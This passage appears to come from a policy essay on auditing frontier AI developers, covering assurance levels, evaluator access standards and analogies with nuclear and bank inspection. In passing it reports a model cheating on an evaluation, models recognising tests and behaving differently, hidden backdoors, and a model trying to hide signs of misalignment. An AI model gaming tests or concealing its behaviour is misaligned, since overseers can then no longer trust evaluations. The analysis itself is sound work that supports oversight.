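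At **AAL-3**, auditors take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. Brundage and colleagues think this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

**AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. This is also out of reach. A dishonest developer may be able to hide a backdoor even from someone with the weights, so auditors may need to verify how the company trained the model, and existing proofs of training cover only small models.

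The scale would make audits easier to compare. A buyer who saw "AAL-1" on a report would know not to take it as proof that the company has no problems. But someone has to check that auditors award the levels honestly, especially when the audited company pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisor modelled on the body that oversees accountants of listed US companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also make findings expire automatically once the underlying facts change. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, would have started to expire before they finished writing it.

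The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Tying access to the question under study is sensible, since an evaluator measuring a refusal rate doesn't need gradients. But "sufficient" is as open to dispute as the Code's "appropriate", and AEF-1 doesn't specify when each method is necessary.

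The forum has also published minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. An evaluator can refuse a contract that doesn't meet them, but this puts pressure on the company only if other evaluators refuse too. The AI Office's call for participants cites these conditions as an example of what a proposal could cover, so they may influence how the Office interprets the Code.

### Inspectors with a right of entry

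Nuclear inspectors in the United States already have something close to what Altman promised evaluators. Under a federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, the operator of a nuclear plant must let inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examine its records, premises and activities, and must give them a rent-free office if the commission requests one. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they show identification and meet the site's security and safety rules. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

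Apollo's position at OpenAI is much weaker than a nuclear inspector's. Apollo may interview only people whom OpenAI has approved, while a nuclear inspector can enter a control room at night and choose which operators to talk to without asking the company.

Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, bank examiners can examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report to the government, and the bank generally can't publish their findings. An AI regulator could adopt the same arrangement, which would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

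Neither regime fits AI well. Nuclear plants and national banks need a licence or charter to operate, so the authorities know where to send inspectors and can shut down an operator who keeps them out. AI developers generally don't need a licence to train a model. The EU's notification duty fills part of this gap, but the Commission might still not learn of a model if the company fails to report it.

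Inspectors of plants and banks also work to detailed standards. An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, and a nuclear inspector can check a pump against its specification. But no regulation specifies how to score a model that cheats on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. An AI inspector might therefore be unable to tell whether the company had passed, even with unfettered access.

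A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. On-site inspectors could reduce this problem by studying records of the model's ordinary work, although no rule modelled on plant inspections would cover how to interpret those records.

Even where the standards are clear, a right to inspect doesn't guarantee action. The Federal Reserve examined Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found.

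### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal right of access is that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can't insist on anything. METR and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack both acknowledged that wanting to keep companies cooperating had influenced their reports. An inspector with a legal right to return has less reason to soften a report.

A voluntary system also covers only the companies that choose to take part. The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies and found no public sign of outside testing at four of them. A company that pays for a long assessment and delays its release to fix what the assessors find may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal duty would impose similar expenses and delays on every developer it covers.

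Developers' most serious objection is that each additional person with deep access could leak trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. A government that collected weights from several companies would be an obvious target for spies. But inspectors can work on the company's own computers without taking a copy, as nuclear inspectors work at the plant. The EU's regulation lets the Commission set the conditions of access for each evaluation and requires it to assess an expert's security before appointing them. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so access to the weights is easier to justify when a specific question requires it than as a routine demand.

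Charnock and colleagues note that companies often invite evaluators when no law requires it, and suggest that the benefits of wider access might therefore outweigh its drawbacks. This is weak evidence about compulsory access, because the companies chose the terms themselves and may have judged only those terms to be worthwhile.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. The evaluators with the most experience of frontier models gained it by working with the developers. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have agreements with OpenAI. The Commission could lose some of the best-qualified candidates if it applied this requirement strictly, but a looser approach might let a company's contractor inspect that company for the regulator. Longer contracts with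 the regulator and a ban on working for developers soon afterwards would help, but they would take years to produce enough inspectors.

Some critics of regulation also worry that legislators will set the rules before anyone knows which kind of access works. The experiments support this worry, since the most useful kind of access varied with the model and the flaw. If a law passed in 2025 had required developers to provide sparse autoencoders, it might have wasted a lot of effort.

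That is a reason to keep particular techniques out of statutes, but it isn't an argument against a right of access. Article 92 gives the Commission the power in general terms and lets it specify the technical means in each request, so it can ask for different things as methods improve. But companies can't predict what it will ask for. Published guidance could help, provided the Commission could still make unusual requests when investigating an incident.

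Forcing companies to disclose incidents may also make them less candid. OpenAI told METR about its model's attempts to hide signs of misalignment, although no known contract or law required it to. A company that expected a fine for every such incident might monitor its agents less closely, or have lawyers review what staff write down. Aviation regulators have long faced the same problem, and in the United States pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can often avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly punish concealment more heavily than the incident. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can avoid reporting an incident by interpreting the law's definition of one narrowly. An inspector with access to the logs could check that interpretation.
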